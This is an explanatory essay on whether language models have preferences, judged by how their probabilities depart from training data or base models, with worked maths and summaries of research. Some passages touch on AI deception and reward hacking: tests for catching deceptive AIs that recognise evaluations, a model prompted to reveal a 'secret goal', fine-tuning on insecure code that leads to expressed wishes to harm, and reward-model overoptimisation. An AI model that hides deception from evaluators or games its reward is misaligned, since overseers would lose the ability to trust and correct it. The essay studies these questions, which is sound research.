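# Departure from the training data as a test of whether a language model has preferences

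## Text prediction, fine-tuning and where preferences might show

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A second, much simpler program picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the model again. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. They readily write about what they enjoy and what they would rather not do. Researchers disagree about whether such writing ever shows the model's own preferences or only repeats the habits of the people who wrote the training text.

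The departure criterion is one proposal for telling the difference. It is based on the probabilities a model assigns to text, not on what the model writes about itself. If the model reliably gives some feature of text (a word, a topic, one of two answers) more probability than the training data supports, then by this criterion it has a preference for that feature. The idea goes back to a short forum comment from 2023, and understanding it requires knowing how developers train these models.

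### Predicting the next token

Engineers call the pieces tokens, and each is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For a three-token text, P(w₁w₂w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁w₂). A model that gives every factor therefore defines a conditional distribution over text, which is the probability of each continuation given any opening.

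To train the model, developers run it over a very large body of text and score it at each position with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the average loss. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

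The whole criterion depends on the fact that logarithmic loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the data's. Suppose that after some opening the text continues with A in 60% of cases and with B in 40%, and that nothing in the opening indicates which will follow. A model that gives A the probability q has an average loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is 0.98 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.67 at q = 0.6, where it reaches its minimum. In general, the average loss equals the unpredictability of the data itself plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so a model that favors either A or B beyond its frequency in the data has a higher loss.

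*The Scientist AI*, by the nonprofit LawZero, which works on AI without goals of its own, bases its definition of goals on the same fact. Under this definition, an agent is goal-directed when it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier with the ordinary logarithmic loss does not, because its probabilities follow from what it observed. It does have a preference if its designers give one class double weight in the loss. In the example above, doubling the weight on B lowers the best value of q from 60% to about 43%, a change that no observation accounts for.

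By this definition, a model of human text has no goal *relative to its corpus*, though it can still favor some topics over others. If people write more about Paris than about Lyon, a perfect predictor will too, but that tendency comes from the writers.

The departure criterion uses the training data as its baseline, but other definitions use a different one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of a mouse in a maze. An observer may credit the mouse with the goal of reaching the cheese if the hypothesis that its behavior is optimized for reaching the cheese predicts that behavior well. Goal-directedness is lowest when the mouse moves at random and highest when it always takes the uniquely best step. Randomness seems a fair baseline for a mouse, but it is a poor one for a language model. Any grammatical sentence is extremely far from random tokens,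 so a base model would count as strongly preferring correct English spelling.

### What fine-tuning changes

A base model given a question may answer it, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Companies therefore train their models further before selling them, and any such later training is called fine-tuning.

The simplest fine-tuning method is imitation. Developers collect conversations with good answers and continue training the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss. The resulting model is still a predictor, but of a smaller and more selective body of text.

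In learning from human ratings, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people marked. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what the raters wanted. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a thread of research notes on the forum LessWrong, describes a summarizing model that went through too much of this training. Its probabilities ended up far from the starting point, and its summaries scored high with the reward model, but human readers rated them low because they read like gibberish. By the departure criterion, that model had acquired a preference for a certain sort of gibberish. Either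 it did have that preference, or the criterion counts too many things as preferences.

In mathematics and programming, developers can train a model without raters. A program checks whether the answer matches the known answer or whether the code passes its tests, and training reinforces the token sequences that led to a pass.

Both kinds of reward change which model does best in the earlier example. Suppose A is the right answer 60% of the time and the model cannot tell when. A model that answers in proportion is right in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), and one that always answers A is right in 60%. Cross-entropy favors the proportional model, but a reward for right answers favors the one that always answers A. Reward can therefore push probabilities well away from the data even when training rewards A only for being right.

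### Why "I want money" is weak evidence

If a thriller manuscript breaks off as a kidnapper says into a telephone, "You know what I want. I want", a good base model puts much of its probability on "money" as the next word. An output supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the rival one. If a model with a real craving for money would write "money" here 70% of the time, and a pure predictor would write it 65% of the time, then seeing the word multiplies the odds of a craving by only 1.08, which is almost no evidence.

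Asking the model directly does not help much, because people have written many stories in which a computer confesses to wanting things. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with making paperclips. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI catastrophe, and Marks and his co-authors find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's fine-tuning rewarded such a goal. After that opening, almost any continuation had to name a secret goal, and the model named a well-known one.

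Suppose a prompt involves no kidnapper or secret, such as the start of a soup recipe. If cooks mention money in one recipe in ten thousand and a model mentions it in one in twenty, the text it learned from does not explain the difference. The criterion relies on differences of this kind.

The kidnapper example also shows why we have to distinguish the predictor from the characters it predicts. The kidnapper wants money, and the model has to represent that wish to continue his lines. A novelist does the same without wanting a ransom. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, the pseudonymous writer porby distinguishes goal-seeking at the level of the trajectory, which is the text the model produces, from goal-seeking at the level of the model. Porby argues that a predictor can produce the first whenever its prediction includes a goal-seeking agent, and that it would be a mistake to conclude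 that the model shares that agent's values.

### The exchange of 2023

The criterion came up in a discussion of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton. They asked how people might safely use a powerful language model if it really is a predictor, and gave two reasons for hope. They thought that users could steer a predictor toward many ends through its input, and that it was more feasible to train a network that truly aims at prediction than one that truly aims at something else.

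Hubinger and his co-authors listed "markers of agentic behavior" in an appendix. Most were questions to put to a model, such as whether it wants money, whether it would like to be larger or to control a robot, and what it would do if people tried to shut it down. They recognized part of the difficulty, which is that a predictor will also score high on such questions if it is predicting an agent. They therefore suggested comparing the model with humans, since a model much more agentic than people are is probably not just predicting a person.

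A commenter was unconvinced by the whole list, arguing that predicting what an agent would say is different from being an agent in the sense that causes concern. On this view, a model that was secretly an agent would deviate from prediction in ways that systematically steered toward some goal. Writing "I want money" meets neither condition, because a predictor would write it too and the sentence doesn't bring any goal closer.

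Hubinger's side conceded most of this in reply. They agreed that the markers mostly do not test whether a model is a predictor, although differences in the markers between training methods are still some evidence. If the model is a predictor, the markers measure how agentic the predicted character is, which matters a good deal to anyone who fears a model that simulates a malign agent. This seems right, since a convincing simulation of a thief with access to a bank account can empty the account. But the commenter's test is still the one aimed at the model itself.

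The commenter asked for both deviation and steering toward a goal, but the departure criterion requires only systematic deviation. It is a test for preference, which is weaker than agency, so a model that consistently overuses a particular adjective can pass it without steering toward any goal.

*Agents vs Predictors*, a later work by one of the paper's authors, proposes different tests. The first fills a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that cares about behaving well should still behave well, whereas a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and continue the bad behavior. The second tells the model what most helpful AI systems do in a given situation. The predictor should shift more than the agent, though the agent will shift somewhat, because what other helpful systems do is evidence about what helps. The second test can therefore rank models against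 each other but cannot classify a single one, and it fails if the model does not believe the information.

A third difference between an agent and a predictor appears over repeated samples. Suppose a researcher stages a situation in which a deceptive AI might think itself unobserved, and 99% of deceptive AIs would recognize the setup as a test. A single deceptive agent will most likely reveal nothing, but a predictor of deceptive AIs spreads its probability over all of them, so about one sample in a hundred should reveal the deception. All of these tests measure how behavior changes with the evidence in the prompt, which the plain departure criterion does not.

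According to *The case for predictive models*, a later LessWrong post, readers mostly liked the 2023 paper but discussed it little, partly because of its length.

### Predictors without goals

porby's name for a system without preferences of its own is "goal agnostic". The definition has two parts. Nobody can usefully describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world, and a random sample of its behavior has a negligible chance of being a strong optimizer that resists correction. porby motivates the second part with a machine that has a switch. In one position the machine does nothing and in the other it does as much harm as it can. Taken as a whole it has no unconditional preference, yet nobody would want it in the house. A broadly trained language model, porby argues, is like a switch with an astronomical number of positions, very few of them harmful,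 and an ordinary prompt easily finds a useful one.

The reason to expect this of predictors is that their training scores only the match between input and output, not anything downstream. Such a model gains nothing by acting on the world or hiding its inner workings from researchers. But porby limits the claim by defining a "predictor", in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, as a model whose operation amounts to a Bayesian update on its input, *without* fine-tuning that breaks calibration (the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur). The post adds that the most common kinds of fine-tuning do seem to break calibration.

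porby's view and the criterion thus put the border in nearly the same place. They read a crossing differently. For porby, a model that has lost its calibration has lost the argument for its harmlessness, and may or may not have acquired a goal. The criterion goes further and counts a systematic crossing as a preference. The more cautious reading is easier to defend, since the model that always answers A also loses its calibration, and it does so for the sake of being right.

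### The Assistant as a character

Nearly every model that the public uses has been fine-tuned, so the status of fine-tuned models is of most practical interest. Marks and colleagues hold that such a model is still largely an author of characters. It learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, that users talk to. On this account, preferences belong mainly to the Assistant.

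Part of their evidence is that models generalize from fine-tuning in unexpected ways. When researchers train a model to slip security holes into code, it also begins to express a wish to harm people. This does not happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is nearly the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when the prompts didn't ask for the security holes. Most of the internal features that researchers can identify in fine-tuned models also exist already in the base models, and in one study under 1% were new. Outside the chat format, fine-tuned models mostly write as base models do. Given a request for a poem about cats without the markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the metadata of a programming notebook.

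One version of this account would undercut the criterion. If fine-tuning only supplies evidence about who is speaking, then a fine-tuned model's differences from its base model don't reveal a preference, because the model is still predicting correctly given what it has learned about the speaker. Marks and colleagues discuss this view, which treats fine-tuning as conditioning in the sense of probability theory. They judge it somewhat too strong, and their best reason is an experiment with a coin.

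Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offers one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and that stops just as the user is about to say how it landed. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses most readily in other tests, such as a small probability problem, and the other was among those it most avoids, such as a script for poisoning a city's water. When heads led to the probability problem and tails to the poisoning script, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers tried 50 variants, using five tasks of each kind and swapping the sides of the coin. The fine-tuned model gave substantially more probability to the outcome it would prefer, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

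This is exactly the kind of departure the criterion describes. It is hard to explain as better prediction, because knowing the Assistant's character doesn't help predict how a user's coin will land. However, the tasks come from the two extremes of the model's range, and much of the effect for the disliked tasks may come from simple avoidance of harmful text.

It remains unclear whose preference a departure would reflect. Marks and colleagues offer several readings. The network itself may have taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, including the user's lines. They also describe a possibility in which no character holds the preference. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever character holds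 attention best, and the preference for engagement would then lie in how it switches between characters. Each of these cases would produce a departure from the training data, so the criterion could not distinguish between them.

The coin is also an unusually easy example, because everyone knows the odds of a fair coin. For most text nobody knows the odds, so anyone who applies the criterion must first choose a baseline, which could be the data, the base model, or perhaps the base model with a description of the Assistant in its prompt. Real models never fit their data perfectly, so one must also decide how regular a departure has to be before it counts as more than error. It is also unclear whether overusing an adjective belongs in the same class as never letting the coin land on tails. Another open question is what to conclude about a model whose predicted character has plans of its own,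 if the data would lead one to expect every word of those plans.

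## The criterion stated as a measurable quantity

To apply the criterion, a researcher needs two probabilities for the same piece of text. One is the probability the model gives it, q. The other is its probability under a reference distribution, p, which stands for a model without the preference in question. For a prompt x and an output y, the departure is the difference between their logarithms:

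s(y|x) = log q(y|x) − log p(y|x)

The departure is zero when the model and the reference give an output the same probability, positive when the model gives it a higher probability, and negative when the model gives it a lower one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so an output that is twice as likely under the model as under the reference has a departure of 0.69 nats. The probability of a reply is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so the departure of a reply is the sum of the departures of its tokens.

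Averaging s over the model's own outputs gives a single number for each prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) s(y|x)

The KL divergence in the training loss averages over the data instead, and the two usually have different values.

The KL divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of a change without its direction. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared base models with versions trained by reward on problems with checkable answers. Histograms of KL divergence looked nearly the same for tokens the base model wrote and tokens the trained model wrote, but the signed log ratio had two distinct tails, one for each model's favored tokens. The team then had the base model answer competition mathematics problems and swapped in the trained model's token wherever the base model's choice had a strongly negative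 log ratio. Swapping about 10% of the tokens matched the trained model's accuracy. Clearly more swaps were needed when the team chose the positions by KL divergence.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) runs into the same problem with a measure of how well a utility function predicts behavior. A policy that reliably minimizes a utility function gets a positive score for that function. The paper suggests making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random.

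### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for a short story about a teenager, and someone sorts the stories by topic. The reference and the model give these probabilities:

| Topic | Reference p | Model q | q/p | Departure s | q × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.00 | +1.39 | +0.55 |
| Sport | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −0.41 | −0.08 |
| Family | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 | −0.16 |

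The last column adds up to a KL divergence of about 0.31 nats. Averaged over the reference instead, the divergence would be 0.23.

The table already works with topics, because single stories are a poor unit. Any one story has a tiny probability, and two stories that differ by a comma have different departures. The feature-level version of the criterion asks how often outputs have some property. Let Q be the total probability the model gives to outputs with the feature, and P the total under the reference. One can compare them as a ratio, which is 4 here, or through their odds:

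λ = log [Q / (1 − Q)] − log [P / (1 − P)]

The odds of engineering rise sixfold, from 1:9 under the reference to 2:3 under the model, so λ = log 6 ≈ 1.79.

Odds are the better choice because they match a simple model of what happened, called a tilt. The tilt multiplies the reference probability of every engineering story by 6, leaves the others unchanged, and divides by the total so that they sum to 1. The three numbers become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.60, and dividing by their total of 1.50 gives the model's probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. Some tilt will fit any pair of distributions, so a fit on one prompt is not evidence of anything, and the evidence has to come from other prompts.

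A second prompt might ask for a story about a wedding, where the reference gives engineering a probability of only 0.02. If the same tilt applies, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.122 and the probability to about 0.11. Roughly 109 of 1,000 sampled stories would then be about engineering, give or take 10, compared with an expected 20 under the reference. If the model instead always quadrupled the probability of engineering, the count would be 80, and if it always added 30 percentage points, the count would be 320. A researcher can therefore estimate λ on some prompts and check it on the rest.

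There is a theoretical reason to expect tilts from training by reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the common recipe in which training maximizes the expected reward minus β times KL(q‖p), with the starting model as p. The number β sets the price of moving away from the start. The best possible model under this objective is

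q(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that no other distribution does as well. Taking logarithms gives s = r/β − log Z. In other words, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also derives, the departure is the reward divided by β, up to a constant that is the same for all outputs to one prompt.

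With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.18 for engineering stories would produce the model in the table. Raising the share of engineering stories to 80% would double the expected bonus from 0.07 to 0.14, but the penalty would rise from 0.03 to 0.14 and cancel nearly all of it.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and some training methods omit the penalty. Korbak and his co-authors show that the best model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, regardless of the reference model. A reward model may also score engineering highly in one setting and poorly in another. Whether a particular model has a stable tilt is therefore an empirical question.

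### Three strengths of the criterion

The weakest version of the criterion counts any departure from the training data as a preference, so every real model would meet it. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained small models from scratch on numbers written out in English words and drawn from distributions they had chosen. On evenly distributed numbers, training cut the KL divergence from 0.228 to 0.0038. The remaining divergence was small but systematic. The model gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one" that also occur inside many longer ones, though nothing in its training rewarded this.

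The full departure criterion also requires the departures to be toward the same feature across many prompts and samples. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe a practical way to look for such features without guessing them in advance. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model over ordinary web text and subtract the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. (These scores, called logits, are log probabilities up to a constant for each position, so their differences rank the tokens at one position in the same order as the departure does.) They note the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then count which appear most often across the corpus.

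The method finds real changes. After developers trained a model on false facts about baking and about comments in Python code, words for cakes and cooking became more likely even in text on other subjects. On models in which researchers had planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. But the baking model also had a cluster made almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because its training documents had headings in capitals. By the definition, this departure is as systematic as the one toward cake, yet hardly anyone would call it a preference for capitals. The middle version of the criterion can find a feature, but someone still has to judge whether that feature is a preference.

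The strictest version also requires compensation, meaning the model finds another way to the favored outcome when something blocks it. This comes closest to the demand in the 2023 exchange that deviations should steer toward a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If someone moves most of the cheese to the left and the mouse learns of it, the mouse goes left. By contrast, a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it does nothing when someone widens the pipe.

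A thermostat also fails the test, because it won't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. They treat most AI systems trained by reward in the same way, since the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not. A chat model's weights are frozen too, but a user can at least run the test by describing the changed situation in the prompt.

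In the story example, the prompt could forbid stories about engineering. A plain tilt then leaves sport at one third and family at two thirds, the same proportions as in the reference, so the preference no longer shows. Now suppose that a quarter of the family stories from both the model and the reference are set in a garage full of half-built machines. Under a plain tilt toward engineering stories alone, that share stays at a quarter after the ban. If it rises to a half, the model is compensating. The reference model has to get the same ban, because just mentioning engineering could bring machines into any model's stories.

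McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured something like compensation in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday and technical matters while pushing the models' internal activations toward an unrelated subject at every token. In one case, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being pushed toward the subject of human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, though it included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without the push.

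Part of this self-correction is a reaction to the text already in the response. Given an off-topic opening and no push, the model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than it did under the push. McKenzie and colleagues also found that having on-topic words to continue explained roughly half of the improvement after a correction. So the model shows some resistance to the push itself, but only rarely, and it returns to the user's question. All five models had been fine-tuned for chat, so we can't tell from this experiment whether their base models would do the same.

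### Choosing the reference

These quantities are undefined until someone picks p, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Requests for a random number show this. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of every integer in a range for 15 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Each integer's probability is the sum, over its usual spellings, of the probability that the model writes that spelling and then stops. Without the stopping condition, the probability of "1" would include the probability of "17".

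Fine-tuned models almost never chose round numbers. Excluding the ends of the range, they chose multiples of 10 at 0 to 0.12 times an even share, a departure from even chance of −2.1 nats or stronger. The base models chose them at 0.92 to 1.12 times an even share, so the fine-tuned models depart from their base models too. But people also avoid round numbers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that multiples of 10 are the least popular choices when people pick a random number, because they seem too neat to be random. At least part of the departure disappears when human choices are the reference, and that paper concludes that the models pass on human preferences. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Ansari's base models, which should copy human text more faithfully than the fine-tuned models but don't avoid round numbers.

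The previous release of a model is another possible baseline, and a natural one for anyone who wants to know what an update changed. But comparing the two releases misses whatever they share. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favored 47, 57, 42 and 73, and that the later GPT-4o-mini favored the same numbers. The newer model would therefore hardly depart from the older one.

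The pretraining data would in principle be the right reference, but most prompts of more than a few words occur in the data once or never, which is too rarely to calculate probabilities by counting. Ranga and colleagues invented their number language because no natural language has a known true distribution. The base model can serve as the reference instead, since it gives a probability for any continuation of any prompt. However, it only estimates the distribution of the data, with some error, and companies often don't release it.

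The result changes again if the reference is the fine-tuning data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the places, characters and genres varied in stories written by models. The better a model fitted its fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and training on more examples reduced the variety further. Such a model moves away from its base model by matching the fine-tuning data. If 40% of the stories in that data were about engineering, the model in the table would pass the criterion against its base model but fail it against the fine-tuning data, because it would only be imitating that data.

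That explanation works less well for models trained on human ratings. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested several of these models on nine collections of text. The models predicted the text worse than their base models did, even on conversations like those used to train assistants, and further training on each collection did not close the gap. On their own writing, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. These models depart from both their base models and the available examples of good conversation, which makes a stronger case than either departure alone.

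Even within a single training process, whether a model has gained or lost variety can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two related lines of models, Think and Instruct. After imitation training, the Think model had lost 62% of the base model's variety, on average over 15 tasks. The Instruct model, which started from that Think model, ended up with a loss of 38%, so its output was less varied than the base model's but more varied than the Think model's.

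A reported departure has no definite meaning unless the report names the reference it was measured against. The base model is the most useful computable reference for testing whether a model has preferences beyond those of the people who wrote its training data. The fine-tuning data, where available, should be the second reference, to show how much of the departure is imitation. Human choices on the same task can help explain a departure, but a departure that matches them still counts, because a preference that people share is still a preference.

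### What comes next and what to reply

A base model's probabilities also serve a different purpose from a chat model's. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call the first purpose distribution estimation, which aims to match how often each continuation occurs, and the second response prediction, which aims to return one good answer. They compare the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to follow. If "are" follows the fragment in 60% of texts, a good model gives it a probability of 0.6 after the bare fragment. After the question, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, because it is always the correct answer. The departure is about 0.51 nats, and it doesn't involve any liking for the word "are".

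By the same logic, a reward for right answers favors the model that always answers A. Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants the odds of an event should ask the model to state them, not infer them from the probabilities of its answers. Part of the difference between a chat model and its base model therefore comes from the change in what the model is trained to do, and a researcher who applies the departure criterion without accounting for this will mistake that part for evidence of preferences.

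The direction of the departure can sometimes rule out the explanation that a model is only favoring the most likely answer. Such a model would move toward whatever was already most common, which in the story example is family, at 0.60. The model in the table moved away from family and toward the least common topic.

Response prediction explains less when all the options are equally good. Ansari asked the fine-tuned version of Google's gemma-3-4b for a random integer from 1 to 30, with the start of the reply already supplied, and measured a probability of 1.000 for 17. Any single reply of 17 is acceptable, and only a long run of them shows that the choice is not random. Because training rewards replies individually, it does not push the model to vary its choices, so it is unsurprising that the probability concentrates on one number. This does not explain why the number is 17. The probability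 of 17 rose with fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 pairs and fell in 5, so whatever determines the number differs between models.

The two models must also be at the same point in the same task. Ansari gave the base models two solved examples and let them continue after "A:", and compared them with chat models whose reply already began with "Answer:". Otherwise the measured departure can be badly misleading. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, normally starts its reply with a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. It gives that marker a probability of 0.99965, and a bare integer at the same position a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Against a reference that nearly always answers with an integer, this would be a departure of about −33 nats, which would look like a strong aversion to integers but is entirely due to the format. Ansari avoided this by closing the reasoning section in the prompt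 before measuring.

The model and the reference should also run at the same sampling temperature, preferably 1, and without any rule that cuts off unlikely tokens. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a token, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the reference's probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 would become about 0.02, 0.20 and 0.78 if each topic were a single token.

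## Imperfect learning and the objection that every model would qualify

The simplest objection to the departure criterion is that no model could fail it. No finite model trained on a finite amount of text matches the distribution of that text exactly, so q and p always differ somewhere. And if q gives positive probability to the same outputs as p, one can always define a score s(y) = log q(y) − log p(y) and write

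q(y) = p(y) exp(s(y))

This has the same form as the best model under a reward with a KL penalty, with s in place of r/β. An observer can therefore describe every model as if someone had rewarded it for something, and can interpret any error as a preference.

Both steps are correct, but the second only changes the notation. If a prompt has a thousand possible answers, q and s each consist of 999 free numbers, so the scores predict nothing beyond the probabilities they came from. The tilt in the story example was a single number, and it also gave a testable prediction for the wedding prompt. The objection defeats the weakest version of the criterion. It threatens the stronger versions only if ordinary learning errors also have short descriptions that hold across prompts, as some do.

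### Errors that nobody would call preferences

Chance is one source of error. If writers in general follow some opening with A half the time, and the opening occurs ten times in the training text, there is a 17% chance that A follows it seven times or more. When that happens, a model that fits the text perfectly will depart from the writers' habits. Chance also affects the measurement. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that behavior much rarer than 1 in n almost never shows up in n random trials, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, even though their departures differ by 23 nats. For rare outputs, researchers have to calculate with the model's probabilities directly, as Ansari did with integers.

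A model can also be too simple for its data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. Half of the cases are "no", spread evenly from x = −3 to x = 1, and half are "yes", spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, where the two overlap, the true probability of "yes" is 0.5. An S-curve has no flat stretch in the middle, so the curve with the lowest loss gives about 0.79 at x = 0.9. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss, so minimizing the loss creates the miscalibration here. More data won't fix this error, and every training run will reproduce it.

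Rare text is a separate source of error. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its probabilities as the true ones, so that they had a known standard for comparison. They then trained new networks on a million sentences generated by that model and compared the networks' probabilities with the model's on 500,000 new sentences. Their measure of error is the same quantity as the departure s.

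The new networks underestimated the probability of most of the fresh sentences, and underestimated the rarest ones most. This is partly a mathematical necessity, because s averaged over text drawn from p equals −KL(p‖q), which is negative for every imperfect model. The formula doesn't determine where the missing probability went, but it did not go to the most common sentences. LeBrun and his co-authors damaged sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, and found that a GPT-2 model trained on 30 million sentences gave the broken text far too much probability. By that amount of training, the benefit of further data had mostly leveled off.

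Small errors at each token are enough to produce this. If a model puts 1% of its probability at every position on tokens that could not come next, about 18% of its 20-token sentences will contain at least one such token. Leaving some probability on unseen tokens is good prediction, since a model that gave one zero probability would have an infinite loss if it turned up.

Later work has looked at more specific choices. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that all the base models it tested give less probability per word to sentences with rarer words, but a perfect predictor would do that too. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correct probabilities by counting both orders of pairs such as "men and women" in large web corpora, with 75 pairs in each of eight languages. It compares these estimates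 with the relative probabilities that six open models gave the two orders. Averaged over languages, the models favored the more common order in 73% to 79% of cases, but their probabilities were off by 0.19 to 0.24. If writers use one order 80% of the time, an error of 0.2 means that a model gives that order a probability of about 60% or nearly 100%.

So a model can learn the direction of a human habit and still depart from it on nearly every pair. Imperfect learning may not fully explain this, because a linear readout from the middle layers of one model predicted the strength of the corpus preference with a rank correlation of up to 0.58. However, in two of their four prompts, Yang and colleagues asked outright for the more common or conventional order, so part of the gap probably comes from the difference between continuing a text and answering a question.

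The network's design also matters. In experiments by LeBrun and colleagues, a Transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced its errors far more efficiently than an LSTM, an older design. Tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, can also bias the probabilities, and may explain the excess of short numbers that Ranga and colleagues found. The two orders of a word pair can have different numbers of tokens, and a model can lose probability at each token.

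Filtering is the hardest case, because it produces a perfect tilt. Developers remove much of the web before training. Suppose a filter drops half of the pages that contain profanity and keeps the others. A model that fits the remaining pages exactly gives profane pages half their original odds, so λ = −0.69. In general, if the filter keeps page y with probability k(y), the model learns p(y)k(y)/Z, which is the formula for training by reward with log k in place of r/β. This departure is simple and regular, and every model trained on the same pages will share it. But it exists only relative to the unfiltered web, and disappears when the reference is the text the model learned from. The same problem affects the word-pair study, because its web corpora were not the models' training data.

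Most of these causes affect a base model and its fine-tuned version in much the same way. When the base model is the reference, an error cancels in log q − log p to the extent that fine-tuning leaves it in place. The objection is therefore strongest when the reference is the training data. But fine-tuning adds some accidents of its own, such as the fragments in capital letters that Kocher and colleagues found.

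### Why training should remove a simple tilt

A defender of the criterion can answer that some of these errors are more likely than others to survive training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make this precise with a theorem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group all possible answers to a question by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are in the same class. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely class. The model is calibrated if that class is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

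We can reweight the model's answers by choosing a number t between −1 and 1 for each level of confidence, multiplying the probability of every answer in the top class by exp(t), and renormalizing. By the theorem, the model is calibrated exactly when no such reweighting lowers its average loss.

Take a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. After the reweighting, the probabilities add up to 0.7eᵗ + 0.3 before renormalizing. The log probability of the correct answer rises by t when the top class is right, and falls by log(0.7eᵗ + 0.3) in every case. The average change in the loss is therefore

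log(0.7eᵗ + 0.3) − 0.6t

The slope of this function at t = 0 is confidence minus accuracy, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at eᵗ = 9/14, or about 0.64, which reduces the top class's weight from 0.70 to 0.45. Renormalizing gives a confidence of 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, which matches the accuracy. This lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

If the model had been right 70% of the time, the slope at t = 0 would have been zero. The function is convex (it curves upward everywhere), so no other value of t could have made it lower. The general proof uses the same two facts.

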